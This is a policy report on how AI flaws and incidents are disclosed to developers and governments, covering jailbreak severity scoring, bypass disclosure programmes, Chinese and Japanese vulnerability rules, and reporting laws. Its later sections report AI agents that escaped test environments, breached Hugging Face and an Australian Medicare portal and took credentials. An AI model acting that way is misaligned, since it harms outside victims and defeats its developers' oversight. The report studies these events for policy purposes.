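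Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the earlier and the new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI does not seem to have published its own assessment. The controls ended on 30 June. No law required a retest, but it seems to have mattered a great deal to the model's return.

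The repair, a new classifier, also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop noted that the restrictions would probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security.

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much can the attacker do that existing tools don't already allow?
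- For how many different offensive tasks does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The Amazon finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. UK AISI's finding might score higher. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor, meaning they unlocked requests unlikely to do harm. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description.

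One weakness of the June draft when applied to flaw C is that it counts the tasks a jailbreak unlocks but not the developers it affects. A method that worked on eight companies' chatbots could score the same as one that worked on a single chatbot. The group has since published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework.

Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them. It set no time limit and did not define "significant". The promise covers only the US government.

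### Disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for developers on taking reports from outsiders. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces it as a study of how far cybersecurity methods can help with generative AI. The two bodies define a safeguard bypass as any technique that gets round the protections in or around a model, including jailbreaks, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection. Flaws B and C both involve a safeguard bypass.

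The advice covers Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, which give people a way to report bypasses, and Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which also reward people for reporting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies considered the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic a useful strategy, comparing them to the vulnerability disclosure that makes ordinary software more secure. They expected such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release.

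They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a company without sound basic security might mishandle them. Their suggested principles draw on the NCSC's existing Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, UK AISI's evaluations and its experience judging the Gray Swan challenge, according to Professional Security.

The toolkit needs adapting because AI flaws differ from software bugs in a few ways. Some developers train the model itself to refuse and others add a separate classifier, so it may not be obvious which team should receive a report. Georgetown University's think tank CSET had earlier observed that vulnerabilities in machine-learning models are often harder to pin down than ordinary bugs but can be easy to exploit. The number of valid reports could also be very large. Research by one of the AI Frontiers writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in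 two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

A software team can count open bugs and try to reach zero, but a chatbot developer will never reach zero, so it learns more from measuring how long a skilled attacker needs to succeed. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, used that measure. Its testers could bypass every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, as Computer Weekly reported.

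NCSC and UK AISI left open how public these programmes should be and which incentives would suit them. Parsons (2026) addresses both questions in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, written for Intigriti, which sells bug-bounty services and so has an interest in the answer. Google has rejected the idea for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. It trained a classifier against one technique in weeks but had to redesign its safeguards to deal with another.

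### The agreements and their secrecy

The institutes depend on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. The US institute signed its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Under these agreements, it was to get access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

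On 5 May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day and had expanded one with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

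Neither institute appears to have published the text of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell how long a finding stays confidential, whether a developer can veto publication, or what happens if a developer refuses to fix something. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025, UK AISI's post is dated the next day, and NIST's notice followed on 25 September. This looks like an arrangement in which the developer publishes first and the institute then endorses its account.

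The secrecy helps testers get access, since a developer would be unlikely to give them a model without safeguards, or the design of its monitoring system, if they might publish what they learned. But it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the developer fixed the flaws the testers found.

### Who else in government sees a finding

CAISI shares its work with other US agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and ten national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. Officials from across government may join an evaluation, and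 they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

CISA's membership in TRAINS could help with flaws like the two in ChatGPT Agent, because CISA already has a process for warning software vendors. But there is no public account of a finding passing from TRAINS into VINCE, and a flaw in a hosted product may not need to go through VINCE if the developer fixes it in a day.

The NSA's membership raises the same worry as Gold Eagle, that the agency might use a flaw for its own hacking. CISA has ruled this out for reports made through coordinated disclosure, but neither NIST nor UK AISI seems to have done so for its findings. The danger is smaller when the developer already has the report and is working on a repair, as in the documented cases.

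The classified cyber test under the June 2026 executive order may also reveal flaws in the models that developers volunteer for it. CAISI helps the administration test models before release, but NIST describes CAISI as leading the unclassified evaluations. A flaw found in a classified test could be harder to pass on to the developer, since most of its engineers presumably lack security clearances.

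The White House has been taking closer control of the institute. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, whose White House source blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Developers might welcome faster decisions after what happened to Fable 5. They might also become more cautious about which flaws they show to testers who work close to the officials who can restrict a model.

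A separate White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from October to produce recommendations. Its task includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It could propose firmer rules for incidents, though voluntary agreements may still cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

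### What passes between countries

The UK and US institutes have the closest relationship. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff expertise. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 the next month. The US institute also planned to work with the UK institute to give both developers feedback on safety improvements, according to Tech Monitor. Because both institutes tested these models with the developers' consent, each government could learn of the same flaw directly.

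A wider group began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI describes the network's recent output as best practice and open questions in evaluation. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Such leaks are the kind of harm that flaw B causes.

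The network therefore helps governments agree on how to test for a flaw like B, but its publications don't describe a procedure for members to send each other unpatched flaws. UK AISI's separate partnerships also focus on research. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers evaluation methods and research findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June covers cooperation on risks.

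Some information about incidents crosses borders. When UK AISI discovered that models had gone beyond the scope of one of its cyber tests in July 2026, it told OpenAI, an American company, on 3 August.

The institutes handle models from countries outside the partnership differently. CAISI has assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the testers need no agreement with its developer and are not bound by confidentiality terms. An American developer gets a private report and time to fix a weakness, while a Chinese developer may first learn of one from a public assessment. However, these assessments have mostly covered the models' capabilities, and the institutes may contact some developers privately.

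### Whether to publish, and whether to tell rivals

One argument for publishing findings is that developers have reasons to play down or ignore flaws. They grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that nobody else can see, and admitting that one worked damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue a developer, which gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered. Published findings would show customers and lawmakers how well safeguards work and put some pressure on developers that are slow to act.

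The main argument against publication is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and a fix that only makes the jailbreak harder to use never makes publication completely safe. Institutes also have their own reason for restraint, because developers can withdraw their access.

UK AISI has found a workable middle course in publishing results without the working attack. Davies named Fable 5 and said roughly how far his team had got, but didn't explain how they did it. In September 2026 the institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Trends Report gave combined figures. All three disclosures inform the public, though combined figures don't help a customer choose between two chatbots.

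Other developers need enough detail to test their own models, and UK AISI sometimes publishes it. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Publishing such research makes it available to every developer, including those with no agreement with the institute, but also to attackers.

Private warnings would be safer than public ones, and the institutes are unusually well placed to give them. CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. If its testers found a flaw in one company's model, they could check the other developers' models for it and tell each company its own result without naming the first. They may already do this, but no published account mentions it. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe a private exchange about their own systems. The terms of the agreements are secret and may limit what testers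 can reuse.

*Policy Pulse* (2026) is a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers. After UK AISI found another universal jailbreak in the spring, the newsletter argued that such findings are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The finder often has to do the coordinating, though Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks at least lets researchers report the same method to other affected companies.

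Defences are easier to share than weaknesses because nobody has to admit to a flaw. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and planned to give its approach to the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build something similar. Companies that had never worked with the agency could then benefit from its expertise.

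Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, much like the coordinating center that Longpre and Appel proposed. The clearinghouse would also grade reports by a common standard, notify the relevant government bodies, set a limited embargo, and later publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. An institute could do the technical work now, since it already has the models and the testers. Publishing would be harder, because the institute would be ranking the companies whose cooperation it needs.

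## How do China, Japan and other countries route AI flaws?

China requires companies to tell the government about security flaws in their products within two days. Japan relies on voluntary reports to a public agency, which normally informs other government bodies only once a fix exists. Both countries designed their systems for ordinary software, so both systems suit flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) and flaw D (the bug in ordinary software that an AI found). Neither clearly covers flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models).

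### China's two-day rule

Three Chinese agencies issued rules on security flaws in network products on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates supervision and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has overall charge, according to a note by two lawyers, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). The Ministry of Public Security pursues people who use flaws to commit crimes, according to the note's Chinese version, *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (段 and 解, 2021).

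The rules apply to companies that provide hardware or software, to network operators, and to anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws. They forbid illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. They also forbid giving technical support, advertising or payment services to someone who uses flaws in attacks.

In China, reports go to the industry ministry's platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities. The two-day limit for reporting probably binds vendors, as The Hacker News says in *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021). Mok's summary for a legal publisher, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), also puts the duty on product providers. Article 6 of the rules, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network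 Products*, only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report vulnerabilities. However, Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, quotes a translation of the limit and says that it binds independent researchers.

Suppose a Chinese company sells a product that contains the server program in flaw A, and a researcher emails the company a malformed request that runs commands. Under Article 5, the company must already have an open channel for such reports and must keep a log of them for at least six months. It then has two days to send the ministry the details, including the product's name, and will rarely have finished a patch by then.

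Unlike the EU's 24-hour rule, the Chinese duty also appears to cover flaws that attackers are not yet exploiting, so a company would presumably have to tell the ministry about flaws its own testers find.

The rules predate ChatGPT by more than a year, and it is unclear whether officials treat a jailbreak as a security vulnerability in a network product. A company whose chatbot has flaw C could argue that its software works as designed and that users are breaking its terms of use. Flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data) would be harder to exclude from the rules, because an outsider obtains records that the product should protect.

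### AI entries in China's databases

China has two well-known national catalogues of flaws with similar names, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) and the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). The CNVD works with the national computer emergency team, CNCERT.

CNNVD lists flaws in AI software. Vulners' *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK 安全漏洞* (2026) reproduces a CNNVD entry of 20 February 2026 for a bug in the toolkit that programmers use with Google's AI cloud service. Versions before 1.131.0 let an attacker plant a script in the charts the toolkit draws. On 26 February, CNNVD added a flaw in Flair, an open-source framework for processing language. According to Vulners, Flair rebuilds program objects from untrusted data, which can let an attacker run code. The Flair flaw has a severity score of 8.4 and closely resembles flaw A.

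Both flaws are in ordinary code around a model. Each entry's title is the product's name followed by "security vulnerability", and nothing in either entry marks the product as AI. It is unclear whether either database or the ministry's platform has a separate section for AI products or accepts model-level flaws.

CNVD also sends warnings. In the week of 10 January 2022 it recorded 595 flaws, according to its weekly bulletin, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2022). It classed 368 of them as zero-days, which usually means that no patch existed when the flaw became known. It sent 37 notices to organisations in important sectors such as banking, insurance and energy, and 35 to telecoms companies. CNCERT's regional branches checked and dealt with another 1,218 cases involving important local bodies.

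### Japan's voluntary route

Japan's scheme, the Information Security Early Warning Partnership, has run since July 2004. Its rules are in a notice from the economy ministry (METI), *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程* (2017), which it last amended in June 2024. The notice recommends conduct and imposes no penalties.

Two bodies do the work. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which has begun to call itself the Innovation Platform Agency in English, receives reports. JPCERT/CC, Japan's counterpart to the CERT Coordination Center, deals with the developers. A report of flaw A would go through these steps:

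1. The finder sends IPA her name, her contact details, the product's name and a description of the flaw. She may write to the developer as well, and she can refuse to let IPA pass on her identity.
2. IPA checks that the report is complete, within scope and not already public, and passes it to JPCERT/CC.
3. JPCERT/CC notifies the developer, asks it to confirm the flaw and sets a publication date. It weighs the time the developer needs for a fix, any coordination abroad and the risk of a leak.
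4. The developer prepares a fix or workaround by that date.
5. IPA and JPCERT/CC publish the flaw and the remedy on Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), a public website.

The finder should keep the flaw secret until publication and consult IPA before telling anyone else. IPA may drop a report if it suspects she found the flaw illegally, so she should test only her own copy of the server.

If a developer suspects that other companies' products share a flaw found in its own, it should tell JPCERT/CC, which then notifies those companies. This step would suit flaw C well, but a developer that receives a jailbreak through its own reporting address has no such duty.

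Japan's scheme is much slower than its design suggests. IPA and JPCERT/CC's quarterly count, *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況* (2026), lists 3,236 software flaws published by the end of June 2026. Only 28% of them were published within 45 days of IPA accepting the report, and about a quarter took more than 300 days. Another 2,649 reports were still open.

When a developer does not answer, JPCERT/CC publishes the developer's name and, after three months of silence, the product's name. A committee of independent experts can then approve publication of the flaw without the developer's help. Since 2011 the scheme has named 251 unresponsive developers. It regained contact in 53 cases and published the flaw in 38, which leaves 160 unresolved. CERT/CC, by contrast, does not wait for a reply.

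### How Japan treats AI systems

The METI notice does not mention AI. It defines a vulnerability as a security weakness that could let an attack, such as a virus or unauthorised access, damage a system's functions or performance. For web applications, the definition also includes cases in which many people can reach information that access controls should protect. The scheme covers only flaws that could affect many people.

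Flaw A fits this definition, and so does flaw B if the assistant is a product that many companies use. Flaw C is a doubtful case. The finder could argue that a jailbreak damages the chatbot's refusal function, but the chatbot otherwise performs normally.

Hosted chatbots raise a second difficulty, because the notice covers web applications only on sites that mainly expect visitors from Japan. IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップの紹介*, a short guide to the scheme, gives sites written mainly in Japanese or with a ".jp" address as examples. An American company's worldwide chatbot site would probably not be covered, but its phone app could count as a software product, which the notice covers if it is used in Japan.

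A Japanese chatbot site would be within scope, but IPA reports website flaws directly to the site's operator without involving JPCERT/CC, and nothing is published on JVN. If flaw C affected three Japanese chatbot sites, IPA would handle three separate cases, and other developers would have no public notice to learn from. The same applies to flaw B if the cause lies in one company's website.

AI software flaws have also reached JVN through JPCERT/CC's work with incident response teams and other sources abroad. Between April and June 2026, JPCERT/CC posted warnings from these sources about CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, and about Ollama and SGLang, two programs that run models. The Ollama flaw let an attacker read and write memory outside the permitted area, so it is a conventional software bug, like flaw A. The quarterly report sorts new reports from finders by product type, such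 as web applications, routers and phone apps, and lists no AI category.

IPA also maintains JVN iPedia, a Japanese-language catalogue that had 290,167 entries by June 2026. It combines Japanese vendors' advisories, JVN notices and translated records from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to IPA's *2026年第2四半期 脆弱性対策情報データベース JVN iPedia の登録状況* (2026). Because it depends on these sources, it will miss most jailbreaks for the same reason the EU's database does.

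IPA also publishes a digest of AI security news. *AI セキュリティ短信 2026年8月号* (2026) sorts the news into the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, attacks that misuse AI, and AI safety, which US announcements often confuse. The digest only summarises published news and doesn't take reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute is also working on incident response. In May 2026 its chief researcher presented an "AI Incident Response System" that extends cybersecurity methods to AI (Nimura, *AI-IRS*, 2026).

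### More reports, and a new law

Reports to the Japanese scheme are rising quickly. IPA received 182 reports about software products between April and June 2026, compared with 63 in the same months of 2025. Reports about open-source software rose from 17 in the last quarter of 2025 to 79. IPA and JPCERT/CC do not say how many of the reported flaws AI found.

IPA analyst 川口 (2026) warned in a July talk, *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応*, that AI-found bugs could overwhelm the people who process reports, to the point where IPA and JPCERT/CC stopped functioning properly. He also expected researchers to point their AI tools at popular Western software first, so flaws in products sold only in Japan would be found later. As a personal opinion, he suggested moving away from central handling and helping each sector decide which flaws matter most to it. He did not discuss model-level flaws.

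Since 1 October 2026, Japan has also required designated operators of essential infrastructure to register their critical computers and report certain intrusions, under an act that parliament passed in May 2025. *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026), by the law firm Miyake (三宅法律事務所), explains these duties. If a power company on the list lost data from a registered system through flaw B, it might have to report the intrusion. Reporting would still be voluntary for a researcher who found the flaw first.

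In *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応*, 渡邉 (2026), a lawyer at the same firm, advises providers of equipment, software and cloud services that Article 42 of the act gives them a direct role in handling vulnerabilities. This could matter to a company that hosts models for infrastructure operators. According to IPA's *2025年度 情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 第3回会合 開催結果概要* (2026), its study group on vulnerability handling was already discussing how to revise the METI notice to match the act, and members urged speed in February.

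### The two designs compared

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes, for companies that provide network products | No, except for certain intrusions at designated infrastructure operators |
| Does the state learn of a flaw before a fix exists? | Yes, in most cases, because the ministry must hear within two days | IPA does; other government bodies normally hear only after a fix exists |
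| Is the catalogue public? | CNNVD and CNVD publish entries; it is unclear who can read reports on the ministry's platform | JVN and JVN iPedia are public; IPA and JPCERT/CC keep unpublished reports confidential |

The second row needs some qualification for Japan, because IPA is itself a public body under the economy ministry. The METI notice lets IPA or JPCERT/CC warn government bodies and infrastructure operators early if a flaw could seriously affect essential services. They may do so only once a remedy exists and they have consulted the developer. Between April 2018 and June 2026 they gave 101 such warnings, 56 to the electricity sector and 45 to government bodies.

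Japan's JPCERT/CC has been working more often with China's CNCERT/CC, South Korea's KrCERT/CC and Taiwan's TWNCERT on flaws in Android products and in products that contain open-source code. This cooperation is a practical route for flaw D, since manufacturers across Asia may ship the same compression library. But if JPCERT/CC's warning reached a Chinese manufacturer before a patch was ready, the manufacturer would presumably have to tell its own ministry within two days. Japan's restriction on early warnings would then keep the flaw secret only inside Japan.

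### Does early reporting arm the government?

A government could use reports of unpatched flaws for its own hacking. This objection also applies to Gold Eagle and the EU's 24-hour warning, but it is stronger against China's rule, which appears to cover flaws that no attacker knows about. If Chinese companies repaired software at a pace similar to that in Japan's figures, the ministry would know about most flaws more than six weeks before the public did. This is a rough estimate, because some developers finish a fix well before publication. It also shows only that the government could misuse the reports. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that it had, since hacking teams rarely reveal where they learned of a flaw.

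Supporters of China's rules can reply that a government can't protect banks and power stations from flaws it doesn't know about. CNVD's weekly notices are some evidence that Chinese authorities warn defenders. The rules also forbid any organization or individual to use flaws to endanger network security, according to The Hacker News. However, a government may not see its own intelligence work as endangering its networks, and the agencies that would enforce the ban belong to the same state.

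Japan's approach gives infrastructure operators some of the same benefit with less risk, because they receive the fix along with the warning. The drawback is that the warning has to wait for the fix. If attackers already know about a flaw, a power company would benefit from hearing sooner, even if all it could do was disconnect the affected machine.

Japan's safeguard also depends on how IPA separates its work. 川口 describes a security center whose staff include people from the Self-Defense Forces and prefectural police, and the 2025 act gives IPA the job of analysing information the government collects. The METI notice bars IPA from disclosing a flaw to third parties without a legitimate reason, but it doesn't specify what IPA's analysts may do with one.

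A ministry that heard of a flaw on the second day could not use the information if the developer had already repaired the flaw, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But jailbreaks and backdoors in open-weight models can remain usable despite any fix. If Chinese officials do expect reports of such flaws, those reports would stay useful to an attacker for far longer than reports of ordinary bugs. Under Japan's rule, the government could wait indefinitely for a remedy to such a flaw, unless JPCERT/CC accepted a partial measure such as an output filter.

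## How quickly did authorities learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

First notices of AI incidents in 2026 came from about a week to almost twelve weeks after the event. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, and contacted the company the same day. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breached Medicare website 83 days after the breach. In both cases OpenAI wrote directly to the victim. No public account seems to describe a first notice going through CISA's reporting form, VINCE, Gold Eagle or a sharing center.

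### Four sets of dates

In each case below, AI agents under test went beyond the systems they were supposed to use. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | First notice to the victim or an authority | Public knew | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already found the attack | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 7 days |
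| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Models exceed the scope of the UK institute's own tests | 25–28 July | 3 August | The institute ran the tests | Unclear | 6 days, from the institute to OpenAI |

Notice of the Medicare breach came 83 days after the breach, counted in either Australian or US dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which would make 84 days, but the agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the US.

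Much less is public about Anthropic's case. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Claude models left their test environments and got into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests date back to April and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. If the earliest breach also happened in April, the public heard about it at least 91 days later. When Anthropic discovered the breaches and told the three organisations matters more, because a victim can replace stolen passwords without a public announcement.

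In the UK case, the government's AI Security Institute knew before the developer, OpenAI. It told OpenAI directly, as it does with its other findings.

### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it three days after the attack ended. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

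On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A central clearinghouse could hardly have matched the two cases much sooner, because OpenAI had nothing to report until 19 July.

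It is less clear when OpenAI informed the US government. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a spokesperson says the company communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and an unnamed person says contact began when OpenAI learned of the breach. Neither named the agencies, which may have included CISA.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to warn people. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test had reached the open internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). OpenAI let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Around the same time, the models began finding Hugging Face credentials, although OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the later breach. A warning in May would still have given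 Hugging Face more than six weeks to look for exposed credentials.

The agents carried out much of their attack on Hugging Face within 13 hours. A developer that noticed such an attack at the start and met a 24-hour reporting deadline might therefore report it only after it was mostly over.

### An email to the wrong inbox

Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

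OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but sent nothing to Australia for at least another 29 days.

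After OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the news still took two weeks to reach the public:

| Time since the email | What happened |
|---|---|
| 35.5 hours | Cybersecurity staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 4 days | They began to test whether the flaw was real |
| 5 days | They confirmed it |
| 9 days | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard |
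| 14 days | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public |

This delay was partly due to where OpenAI sent its report. It emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff first checked whether the claim was true, as they would with any flaw report. That would be right for a researcher's report of flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models), but an intruder had already used this flaw, and the national officials who deal with intrusions needed to know at once. Copying in the National Cyber Security Coordinator would probably have saved more than a week.

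According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), a later summary based on another outlet's report, lists credentials among the data retrieved, though no personal health records. If the summary is right, the first notice was wrong on a point that affects what a victim should do first. Early notices often contain errors, so senders have to follow them up.

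Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that, "at this stage", nobody was believed to have accessed personal information.

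### Who had to report

Most duties to report a cyber incident fall on the victim or the maker of a flawed product. In the two OpenAI cases, OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, knew the most, but no law seems to have clearly required it to tell either victim. Constantin notes that the EU's rules on serious incidents may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face attack.

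California's law comes closest. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to four events:

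- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

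Neither OpenAI case is known to have caused injury, or damage on that scale, so only the last event could apply. The Hugging Face evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests might not protect OpenAI. But the company could argue that leaving a test environment isn't deception, and that stealing the answers to a benchmark doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

If the law had covered both cases, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident to California by 4 August and the Medicare incident by 27 August. It emailed Services Australia two weeks after the second date. Even a report filed on time might not have helped the Australian government, because the law allows California's officials to pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the US federal government and state agencies but doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

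Members of the public can also submit confidential reports of critical safety incidents through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The portal would be of little use to someone who finds flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models), because none of the incidents on the list has happened yet.

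Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed anything, because reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report, but the information in it will be anonymised and combined.

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November under a different law, the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit asks for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta also said that the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

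These are allegations, and OpenAI has described its own failings more mildly. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The choice of a general business law fits the narrow scope of SB 53, since a prosecutor relying on its reporting duty would first have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident.

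OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI also asks for stronger cybersecurity during model development, but doesn't mention a duty to notify the affected organisation.

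New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Under that deadline, a report on Medicare would have been due by 15 August if OpenAI had made that determination by 12 August. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the New York act as building on California's, so New York may also see disputes over which events count.

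### The Australian inquiry

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

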